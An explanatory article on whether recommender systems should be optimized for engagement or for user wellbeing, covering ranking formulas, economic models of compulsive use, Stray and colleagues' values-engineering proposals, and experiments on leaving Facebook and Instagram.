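# Optimizing recommender systems for engagement or for user wellbeing

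## Why can a feed that people keep using still leave them worse off?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, often without a search query. Such systems choose what appears in social media feeds, which video or song plays next, and how news pages and online shops are arranged. They grew out of the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which predicted what a person would like from the choices of people with similar tastes. Most large recommender systems now work mainly by predicting whether a person will click, keep watching, reply or share.

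Since the 2010s, researchers such as Jonathan Stray, at the University of California, Berkeley, and campaigners at the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation, have argued that engagement is the wrong thing to aim at. They held that what people click on is a poor guide to what is good for them, or even to what they would say they want. Some knowledge of how a feed works and a little arithmetic show where this argument can answer the objection that nobody forces anyone to open an app, so people who keep coming back presumably get something out of it.

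### From billions of posts to one screen

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. It is partly an insiders' account, since several contributors worked at Meta, Google or Spotify. First, people and machines moderate the content, removing items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and deliberately loose filter, called candidate generation, cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand. A ranking model then scores each candidate, usually by predicting how the user will respond to it, and the highest-scoring items go into the feed. Because these steps score each item by itself, many systems finish with a re-ranking pass that compares the items with one another, so that the user doesn't get a long run of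 posts about the same football match.

The industry uses the word "engagement" loosely. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviours that people produce in the normal course of using a platform and that somebody thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. Clicks, watch time, replies and shares all qualify. Survey answers used in ranking are non-engagement signals, because filling in a survey is not ordinary use. Engagement, on this definition, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. It is an attractive proxy because platforms hold many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers.

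To score an item, the system typically predicts the chance of several different responses, multiplies each chance by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a like × chance of a like) + …

Real systems add other terms, such as source credibility, but two posts are enough to show how the formula behaves. The figures in this table are invented.

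| | Argumentative post | Friend's news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply (weight 10) | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a like (weight 1) | 5% | 20% |
| **Score from replies and likes** | **1.05** | **0.50** |
| Chance of a "worth your time" answer (weight 2) | 30% | 80% |
| **Score with the answer added** | **1.65** | **2.10** |

When the formula includes only replies and likes, the argument scores about twice as high as the friend's news. The designers then add a prediction of whether the user would say the post was worth their time, a question some platforms do ask, and the friend's news scores higher. The two posts tie when the prediction's weight is 1.1.

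The posts, the user and the predicted replies and likes stayed the same throughout. More data could sharpen the estimate that this user has a 10% chance of replying, but it can't settle whether the last weight should be 1 or 2. Choosing that weight is a value judgement about how much a person's verdict on a post ought to count against their urge to answer it. Stray and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economic theory, which is that there is no value-neutral way of adding up what people want, so designers have to choose.

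X, formerly Twitter, ranks its "For You" feed with a formula of this kind. It released the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security-news site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, counts about sixty predicted responses for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will respond in that way, so some readers were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would hardly ever affect the order. Because a weight partly corrects for how common an action is, one can't read a company's values directly from the weights.

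X's formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for every second it predicts the viewer will spend looking at the post. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* approved of the fact that it seemed to have no such term, on the grounds that ranking by how long people pause favours trashy posts that they stare at but would never share.

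*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) gives three things to check before weighting a behaviour: how well it indicates that the user values the item, how easily producers can manipulate it, and how noisy the prediction is. Replies look easy to manipulate, since anybody can post bait. X may now agree. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December 2026, Mick reported that posts the system labels as fishing for replies may lose their reply points. However, one switch was missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that the rule was live.

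### What people do, what they ask for and what is good for them

If the weights express a judgement about value, that value could be of several kinds. A revealed preference is what we infer a person wants from what they do. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked, in a survey, a rating or a setting. A considered preference is a stated preference formed after information and reflection, often looking back on past use. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going. Stray and colleagues find little agreement on how to define it, and measures range from employment and crime figures to asking people whether the conditions of their life are excellent. Flourishing is a life that goes well by a standard that does not depend wholly on what the person wants.

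A user's revealed, stated and considered preferences often agree with one another and with her wellbeing and flourishing. They might conflict in a case that Stray and colleagues raise, in which someone with an eating disorder asks to see dieting videos. Research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with that disorder. Suppose she watches every one to the end. Her revealed preference is for more of them, and so is her stated preference, since she asked. Meanwhile, her wellbeing falls. A year later, in recovery, she wishes the app had shown her something else, which is her considered preference. If she instead never recovered and never regretted watching, nothing she wanted, then or later, would count against the videos. Many people would still say that her life went badly, which is a judgment about flourishing. Stray and colleagues leave open whether a platform may, or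 even must, refuse her request.

Most gaps between behaviour and preference have more ordinary causes. People click without knowing what they will get, settle for what they are shown because they have come to expect little, or want something the platform doesn't offer.

### The bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes the claim that continued use proves satisfaction. It gives the example of a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach, so the host can't tell whether to refill it. With salad, refilling is safe. The paper's model leaves out advertising and profit, and the platform's only aim is to make its users happy. The platform still fails them because it sees only what they do.

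Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item there is a chance *q* that it is still interested. The time spent on each item would be worth *W* if used elsewhere, so an item brings a net gain of *v* − *W* while interest lasts and a loss of *W* afterwards. Each item also has a chance *p*, known in the paper as "moreishness", of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective self decides whether to continue only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

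A session therefore has a stretch that the reflective self wants, 1/(1 − *q*) items long on average, and then a stretch it doesn't want, *p*/(1 − *p*) items long. Adding up gives two formulas:

items consumed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The unwanted stretch adds to the count of items and subtracts from the user's utility. If utility would be below zero, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and the count and the utility are both zero.

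Let *v* be 2 and *W* be 1. The formulas then give:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong pull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly stronger pull | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| No pull, interest lasts longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

A platform that starts with the content in the top row can lengthen sessions from 10 items to 19 in two ways. Making the feed more moreish removes nine tenths of the user's benefit, while offering things that stay interesting for longer nearly doubles it. In the third row, use climbs steadily as the pull increases, peaks at 20 items just as utility reaches zero, and then drops to nothing. The paper calls this going "cold turkey" and compares it to the familiar case of a very heavy user announcing that they are deleting their account.

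Pull isn't necessarily bad, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* is 2 + *p*. Utility now rises from 10 to about 14.7 when *p* is 0.68, then falls to zero near 0.95. This user would be worse off on a platform that removed every hook than on one that kept quite a lot of them. A platform that maximised use would raise *p* to 0.95.

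Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item, maximising use gets close to the best outcome for users. When the content that maximises use differs from the content that is best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest longer while giving them less value per item, like a string of long instructional videos where one short one would have been enough. A platform can look for warning signs beyond session length, such as fewer people visiting while those who come stay longer, or users leaving as soon as the app suggests a break.

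In this model, the reflective self foresees how its visits will go on average and can decline to start, so a regular user never does worse, on average, than by staying away. The user in the second row still gains 1, but a different feed would have given them 9 more. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, test separately whether a recommended outing is likely to bring a net gain and how far it falls short of the best outing available. The moreish feed brings a gain but falls far short of the best. For a user to be better off with no app, the model would have to include people who misjudge how their evenings will go, a habit that builds up with use, or a link in another app that starts the session before the reflective self can decide.

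The model leaves out habit and any change in the content during a session, as its authors acknowledge. More fundamentally, it assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones. The authors are open about adopting this perspective, and someone who thinks an aimless hour needs no defence could reject it. The model therefore compares revealed preference with something close to considered preference, and doesn't address wellbeing or flourishing.

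### Users who know what they like

More use doesn't always mean more benefit, even for people with good self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always take the option they enjoy most. In each round, the platform offers two items and the user takes one or neither. Popular items please everybody moderately, while niche items delight a few people and mildly displease the rest. Engagement is the number of rounds in which the user takes an item, and utility is their total enjoyment of the items they chose.

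If few enough users love niche items, a platform maximises engagement by showing everyone popular items forever. Each choice adds the same amount to engagement whether the user loves the item or puts up with it. In the paper's main numerical case, where a popular item has an average value of 1, a niche lover the platform hasn't identified already accepts something in about 84% of rounds. Identifying these users can therefore add at most 16 percentage points to their rate, and showing niche items to everyone else loses some choices. However heavily the platform weighs the future, the result holds once niche lovers are rare enough.

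Besbes and colleagues propose a different policy, in which the platform shows each new user one popular item and one niche item. It continues while the user's choices suggest a strong taste for niche items, and switches to popular items once they suggest otherwise. The platform learns tastes from these choices, without measuring enjoyment. If only the present round counts, this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, the loss of engagement shrinks to 0.12% and the gain in utility grows to 53.4%, because the test is short and the benefit lasts. As later rounds are given still more weight, the policy approaches the best possible result for both engagement and utility.

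This result counts against the view that serving users must be ruinous for a platform, but the 53% gain is an average from a limiting case in which people who love the niche become vanishingly rare and their enjoyment correspondingly vast. If one user in a hundred loves the niche, their enjoyment in the model is 99, against 1 for a popular item. Almost all of the gain goes to them, and everyone else has a slightly worse start. Further simulations used a smoother spread of tastes and dropped the assumption that the platform knows how tastes are distributed. Utility again rose substantially with very little loss of engagement when the platform was patient and strong tastes were rare.

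The platform in this model only has to offer a wider range of content and observe what users choose, because their choices are reliable evidence of what they enjoy. That remedy would not carry over to the example of the chips at the party. If one of the two slots holds something hard to resist, the platform may well mistake an impulsive user's choice for a particular taste and serve more of the same. Besbes and colleagues list inconsistent preferences and boredom with repeated content among the extensions they have not made.

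Neither paper measures a real feed. They prove that use and benefit can diverge under stated conditions, but field experiments are needed to show how common those conditions are. The platforms they model are also simpler than real ones, since each maximises a single count. X's formula subtracts points for a predicted mute or "not interested" tap. Penalties like these may demote some of the content that a pure count of use would promote, but only if the user at some point does something to object.

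## What did Jonathan Stray and his co-authors propose?

By 2020, companies that run large recommender systems had spent years correcting feeds that were optimized too heavily for engagement. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues gathered cases from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and elsewhere in which engineers had changed a ranking to promote accuracy, diversity, wellbeing or some other value. To suggest a better method, they drew on AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI system act on the values of the people it works for.

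The 2020 workshop version lists only Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell. According to a footnote in the 2021 preprint, the unnamed employer of the other two authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, had withheld their names from earlier versions. Vendrov and Nixon also wrote under their own names on a forum for effective altruists, people who look for the ways of doing the most good. They argued that aligning recommender systems with users' values was among the best causes effective altruists could take up. In October 2021 they added that the evidence of concrete harm from these systems was "quite weak and speculative", though they thought their main argument still held.

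### How companies dealt with clickbait

Early recommender systems often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded gripping headlines regardless of the content. Stray and colleagues found that companies across the industry responded in three phases. In the first, identification, designers notice a problem and name it, for example "clickbait". In the second, operationalization, they find a procedure for detecting it. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the list, and Facebook also compared a post's clicks with its shares. It was hard to capture even an uncontroversial concept like clickbait with such rules, so Facebook and Flipboard, a news app, trained classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, on examples that people had labelled.

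In the third phase, adjustment, engineers use the labels to change the feed. They can include reducing clickbait in the ranking model's training objectives, or track the amount of clickbait as a key metric and favour product changes that lower it. When serving the feed, they can also remove items that the classifier flags or rank them lower.

Stray and colleagues call this practice values engineering. People label examples according to some value, engineers train a classifier on the labels, and the classifier's output adjusts the ranking. The adjustment can promote items as well as suppress them. Spotify counts a playlist as fair if it has songs by artists at different levels of popularity, and Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change followed the same pattern. Twitter tested a model that scores comments for "toxicity", and the New York Times used it to sort comments before human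 review, but such classifiers can misread what people say in ways biased by race and gender.

Stray and his co-authors mainly object that the practice is reactive. Companies take on one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and the research, labelling and training take months or years. A fix may also create a problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers deal mainly with the problems they can see, which tend to be those of their own social circles, and judge them by their own moral views. A bigger budget would speed up the work but wouldn't change who decides what counts as a problem.

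### Four remedies with different aims

Stray and colleagues suggest judging recommender systems by established measures of wellbeing. Governments already use sets of these measures, and a standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, collects many of those most relevant to AI. They combine reported feelings ("I am tired"), reported facts ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. By these measures, a user might dislike her feed and still count as better off. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray wanted communities to take part in governing commercial systems this way, which brings in their stated preferences about what to measure. A system can't use the unemployment rate to choose which of two posts to show, so somebody has to find a quick measure for each person that tracks the slow one.

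Participatory design would let users and other affected people help design recommender systems. In one project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a volunteer food-delivery service designed its matching system together. Researchers modelled each participant's preferences and combined them by a Borda vote, in which an option earns points according to its place in each voter's ranking. They reported that the new system improved the distribution and that people thought it was fairer. This remedy acts on what people say they want a system's rules to be. It can include people who never use the app, such as residents of a calm neighbourhood where a navigation service sends traffic. Participants are easier to identify for a food-delivery service than for a video platform, which would have to work out who speaks for billions of viewers.

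Under interactive value learning, users would correct the system as they used it, and it would rely less on occasional surveys or a fixed set of labels. Stray and his co-authors observe that the most troubling side effects often come from passive designs, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and that many of these problems ease when people make their intent clear, as they do in a search engine. The approach depends on people stating their preferences, but in their later paper on human values, Stray and colleagues report that most controls never attract more than a few per cent of users. In one experiment, users with controls were more satisfied even though the controls worked at random. Stray and colleagues suggest adding buttons that people would press for social reasons anyway, such as a "respect" button, and using the responses to learn what people value.

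The fourth remedy aims to serve what users prefer on reflection. Many people, for example, report watching more television than they endorse when they look back. Stray and colleagues propose showing a user a summary of the past month's recommendations and use, giving her time to reflect, and asking how well it matched her goals. Because her answer would cover hundreds of items at once, it would be better suited to comparing two ranking systems than to choosing her next video.

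### Which values, and who chose them

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, the larger of the two papers, has 22 authors and came out as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024. To decide which values a system might serve, Stray and colleagues merged four existing lists: a survey of AI ethics policies, a BBC study of users, a collection of wellbeing measures and an IEEE process for ethical design. They took the merged list to a workshop of about 40 people, held through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of roughly 100 organisations. Of the 29 participants who gave their affiliation beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* appears to describe the same workshop, held in September 2020 with researchers, product managers, policy experts, journalists and civil society representatives.

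Almost all of the participants were based in the United States. Stray and his co-authors had expected this, and added ideas from the feminist ethic of care, from African philosophies that stress the bonds among people, and from "techno-moral virtues" meant to be global. They also drew on transcripts of the discussion and on reading that participants recommended, then merged entries over several rounds.

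The final list has a little over thirty values under six themes. Usefulness includes control over one's feed, and wellbeing ranges from mental health to entertainment. Legal and human rights include privacy, fairness and freedom of expression, while public discourse includes accuracy, diversity and tolerance. Safety is its own theme. The last theme, societal values, covers progress, labour, tradition, the environment and duty, which the workshop participants didn't find especially relevant to online platforms. An appendix gives possible measures and designs. For the value of inspiration, it suggests a survey scale of how inspired people feel and a classifier that moves inspiring posts up the feed.

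Some people asked Stray and his colleagues why they listed values when harms seemed more urgent. They replied that a ranking needs a positive goal. For example, a news service that avoids false stories still has to choose among the true ones.

### Seven steps to a more varied news feed

Stray and his co-authors then describe how a company could build a single value into its ranking. They draw on their own experience inside platforms, because companies publish little about the process. In their example, a news service wants readers to understand several political points of view, and hopes that showing them more diverse articles will make them more tolerant. The evidence is mixed on whether feeds lack diversity and whether adding it makes readers more tolerant.

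1. The team researches unintended consequences, including the chance that readers will reject opposing views.
2. It develops a metric. Raters judge whether a set of articles includes "constructive contributions from multiple perspectives", and a model learns to predict their judgements.
3. It considers different designs, such as placing articles from other viewpoints beneath each story. In the example, it decides to change the ranking.
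4. It implements the change. Diversity belongs to a set of articles and not to any single one, so this takes more computing than demoting clickbait.
5. It evaluates the change on old data and then in an A/B test, which compares a small group of users with others who keep the old version. It also advocates for the change inside the company. If engagement falls, the teams concerned negotiate.
6. It sets guardrails, such as a limit on how far later changes may reduce diversity.
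7. It monitors the feed for faults and studies readers, for instance by surveying how they feel about political opponents.

All seven steps happen after somebody has decided to favour diversity, so they expand on operationalization and adjustment but leave identification to whoever already controls it. The 2021 paper found that designers' own concerns dominated identification. Some companies have experimented with involving outsiders in the choice of metric, but the negotiators in the fifth step are all insiders.

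### Behaviour, surveys and raters

A metric needs data, and Stray and colleagues compare three sources.

| Source | Example | Strength | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Dwell time | Vast quantity | Slow readers may look more satisfied than they are |
| Surveys | YouTube's questions about past recommendations | Can ask about exactly the thing of interest | Few people answer, wording sways them, and some give answers that make them look good |
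| Human annotation | Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate stories for importance, public service value and lifespan | Can apply a written standard to an item | Costly and inconsistent, and some labelling work may harm raters' mental health |

Behaviour is evidence of revealed preference. A survey can measure stated preference, considered preference or wellbeing, depending on the question. Paid raters or editors who annotate items record their own judgement, not the user's, which may work better for assessing a value like accuracy than for finding out what a particular user wants.

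Many companies combine the first two sources by training a model on behaviour to predict how each user would answer a survey. Stray and his co-authors consider this a promising way to align recommender systems with human values, but they found almost no public research on it. They also warn that predicted answers are a proxy, so companies have to keep checking them against real answers.

### Learning from "see less often"

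Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, found another way to get more from scarce feedback. They used the rare clicks on Twitter's "see less often" button to work out what more common actions reveal about value. Their data covered three days of push notifications, which alert users to a tweet, so the results don't describe the home feed.

The model gives each notification a hidden yes-or-no property: whether the user valued it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people click "see less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they click it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then a tenth of those notifications were unwelcome, and a reply indicates value with a probability of 90%. In general:

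chance an action goes with no value = rejection rate among notifications with that action ÷ rejection rate among unvalued notifications

The second rate can differ from one group of notifications to another. People often open a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. Suppose they reject 1.4% of the notifications they open. Dividing by 2% would imply that 70% of those they opened were unwelcome. But if people reject 4% of the unwelcome notifications they open, the right figure is 35%.

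An early version of the real model ran into this problem. It started each notification at a 50% chance of being valuable, and a click seemed to lower that to 32%. When the authors accounted for people looking at a notification before rejecting it, a click raised the chance from 50% to 65%. Watching a video raised it to 77%, replying to 93%, and spending more than 12 seconds on the tweet to 95%.

The method assumes that nobody rejects a notification they value, and that rejecting one doesn't cause any of the other actions. Milli and colleagues also had to estimate how people treat notifications they don't value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued half of the chosen ones and none of the random ones, though the latter can't be literally true. They call the estimate rough, and caution that an algorithm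 trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

Users who press "See less often" are stating a preference, and the model extends it to users who never press the button. The model would do little for someone who keeps scrolling against their own wishes, like the party guest who can't stop eating chips. If a user opens a notification and then spends a long time in the app, the model estimates a 91% chance that she valued the notification. It would give the same estimate if she spent the evening scrolling and later regretted it.

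The authors tested whether the estimates came out in a sensible order, and the model did well on this test. They reported no engagement figures, arguing that engagement can't validate a measure meant to differ from it. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers and tracking whether users complain or leave, but they did neither in this study.

### Who decides?

A company that ranks by a wellbeing standard will sometimes show people less of what they ask for, so it can be accused of paternalism. That criticism is much weaker against participation or better controls, which give people more say. The hard case is still the user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. The list of values that Stray and colleagues drew up can support either granting or refusing her request. Under liberty, they write that users should be able to pursue their own good in their own way, and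 under mental health, that platforms shouldn't encourage unhealthy kinds or amounts of use. They don't rank the two values. In the preprint, they describe what to do when a user's control over her feed seems to harm her as an unsolved problem. To refuse her request because she is ill, a platform would also have to infer the illness from her behaviour, which would reduce her privacy.

Stray and his co-authors cite a technique that suggests a middle course. Engineers measure what share of each user's recommendations is "unhealthy", then penalise the system based on the average among the users with the highest shares. In the study they cite, this reduced unhealthy recommendations both for the worst-affected users and on average. The woman in the example could still find a dieting video, but she would be less likely to get an endless stream of them. The platform wouldn't need to diagnose her,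 though someone would still have to define "unhealthy".

Stray and his colleagues argue that a company cannot avoid such judgements by adding up what its users want. Social choice theory, which grew out of economics, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one measure of social welfare. Stray and his colleagues think the theory is useful for analysis but see two obstacles. Preferences are hard to discover, because people may be coerced or addicted and creators have a reason to exaggerate how widely their work will appeal. Someone also has to decide beforehand which options to consider, whose preferences count and which rights no majority can take away, so they hold that no such method is value-neutral.

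Showing posts chronologically isn't neutral either, because it favours new posts and people who post constantly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) warned in a policy brief that chronological feeds can reward spammers, and argued for better ranking designs. If every ranking involves a value judgement, the charge of paternalism is weaker, but that doesn't entitle a company to overrule a user's clear request.

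Stray and his co-authors acknowledge that their papers offer no procedure for choosing between values. They name user juries and the joint design of metrics as possible ways forward, but consider neither well developed. This gap is serious because their work began by objecting to designers' power to choose. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *Like It or Not*, arguing that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation. They dispute the common account that a system recommends what is good for users by estimating their preferences. If they are right, even a fair procedure for weighing preferences would need a further argument that satisfying those preferences does people good.

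The journal version has 22 authors, seven of whom worked at Meta, Google or Spotify, so a reader may suspect that the proposals would require little of platforms. The authors don't answer this directly, but they note that the group also had substantial representation from universities and civil society, and that insiders could describe a process they knew to be workable. This is a good reason to trust the seven steps as a description, but a weaker reason to think them sufficient, since they leave the final decision with the company. The authors do warn of a conflict of interest if companies choose which metrics to disclose. They make no specific policy recommendations because, they say, recommender systems serve too many different kinds of product.

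Stray kept working with platform insiders. He said in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a February 2024 Tech Policy Press interview, that ranking by engagement was useful in some ways but had bad side effects. To look for alternatives, Stray and other researchers had spent a day with people from eight platforms, pooling what they knew about how engagement relates to other signals. The workshop was off the record, which presumably made it easier for employees to speak but makes it harder for outsiders to check what they said.

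## Does ranking by something other than engagement leave people better off?

Studies that pay people to leave Facebook measure the combined effect of everything about it, including friends, adverts, news and the time people spend there. They can't show whether a different ranking would have served people better. Testing that requires keeping people on the app and changing the order of the posts. People who left felt slightly better on average, but the largest test of re-ranked feeds found no gain in wellbeing.

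### Five weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026; design detailed in a 2025 working paper) reports the largest experiment on leaving social media, run before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the comparison covers the other five weeks. Because both groups deactivated for a time, participants could not easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

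Leaving Facebook improved people's scores on an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a gain of 0.060 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Facebook result would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001). The Instagram result looks statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but it missed the researchers' preset threshold after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

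The effect may be larger for some people than this small average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half that and not statistically distinguishable from zero. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. However, the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups were not quite statistically significant.

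Around a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, and participants spent about three quarters of that time on other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, all of which went to other apps. TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter each gained a few minutes. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of its rivals, many of which also rank by predicted engagement, so even a large effect would have been weak evidence about engagement ranking itself.

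Allcott and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the study, the weeks before an election may be unusual, and the participants' friends all stayed on the apps. Some of the team worked at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they also used Facebook less after the payments stopped. Because they had by then experienced the alternative, their later use is better evidence of considered preference than ordinary use is.

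### People who want to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song examined why people don't cut down on social media without being paid to, if less would make them happier. They ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They paid some participants to reduce their use of social media and similar apps for three weeks. Those participants' use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. Others got a tool for setting daily limits on themselves, which they weren't paid to use, and cut their use by about 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks.

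Someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need such a tool. From these results and an economic model, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on their model, and it measures the gap between what people do and what they would choose in advance, not how much happier that choice would make them. The economists also found that people tend to overlook how using social media today increases their use later. The model of the party guest and the chips leaves out this effect.

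Telling people to cut down on social media seems to do little. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments in which researchers asked young adults to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Mental health didn't improve across the more than 870 participants. But the vast majority of those asked to cut back went over their limits, so the trials are better evidence about the effect of advising people to cut back than about the effect of using the apps less.

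### What Twitter's ranking selected

The most direct comparison of what people engage with and what they say they want comes from a study of Twitter users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

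Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier themselves (0.27), although they also felt a little happier (0.12). The chronological tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference.

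When Milli and her colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown, users rated the engagement timeline slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The criticism that engagement ranking ignores what people want is right about political tweets on Twitter but, on this evidence, wrong about the feed as a whole.

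Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement timeline. These changes made the timeline more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without this side effect.

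The researchers assembled the third timeline afterwards from about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Nobody used this timeline, so they couldn't see whether people would have used it more or less. They measured people's stated preferences and how each tweet made them feel at the time. We can't tell from either measure whether using such a feed for a month would improve anyone's wellbeing.

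Newer work has looked for better ways to ask people about their preferences. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviewing participants about what they wanted to see produced a feed that 48% of them preferred to the baseline, while 29% preferred the baseline. When participants filled in structured settings instead, the split was nearly even, at 33% to 28%. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested something more basic, whether 141 people could tell which of two feeds was ranked by a given value. These studies measured preference and recognition, and either could improve without changing wellbeing.

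### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its feed would favour posts that got people interacting with friends and family. He said the change was meant to improve users' wellbeing, citing research suggesting that connecting with people is good for us while passive reading and watching may not be. He also said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

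In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about the change. Under the new system, a like counted for 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or reshare for 30. Interactions between close friends counted for more than those between strangers. The documents also showed that staff had worried about a decline in commenting and posting during 2017, so the change had a business purpose too.

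Comments turned out to be a poor measure of how meaningful a post was, because people comment a lot on things that make them furious. Facebook's own researchers wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were posting more to provoke outrage because such posts now spread further. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed fixes, but according to one memo, Zuckerberg wouldn't approve a broad one if it materially lowered the new metric. Facebook replied that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content.

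By 2021 Facebook had removed the boost that political posts got from predicted comments and shares, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The reported documents deal mostly with what people posted and shared, so they can show that the metric went wrong by Facebook's own standards, but not whether users were happier or unhappier than they would have been under the old ranking.

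### Why platforms might change anyway

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their review after the off-the-record, 18-person workshop that Stray helped to organise. They looked for public evidence to support what the platform participants told them. Their main measure of success is retention, meaning whether people keep choosing to come back.

People use feeds ranked for engagement more than chronological ones. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of pure engagement ranking, because the normal feeds also ranked posts on many measures of quality. In the 2020 experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 70%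 higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its normal one, and 20% higher in Instagram's.

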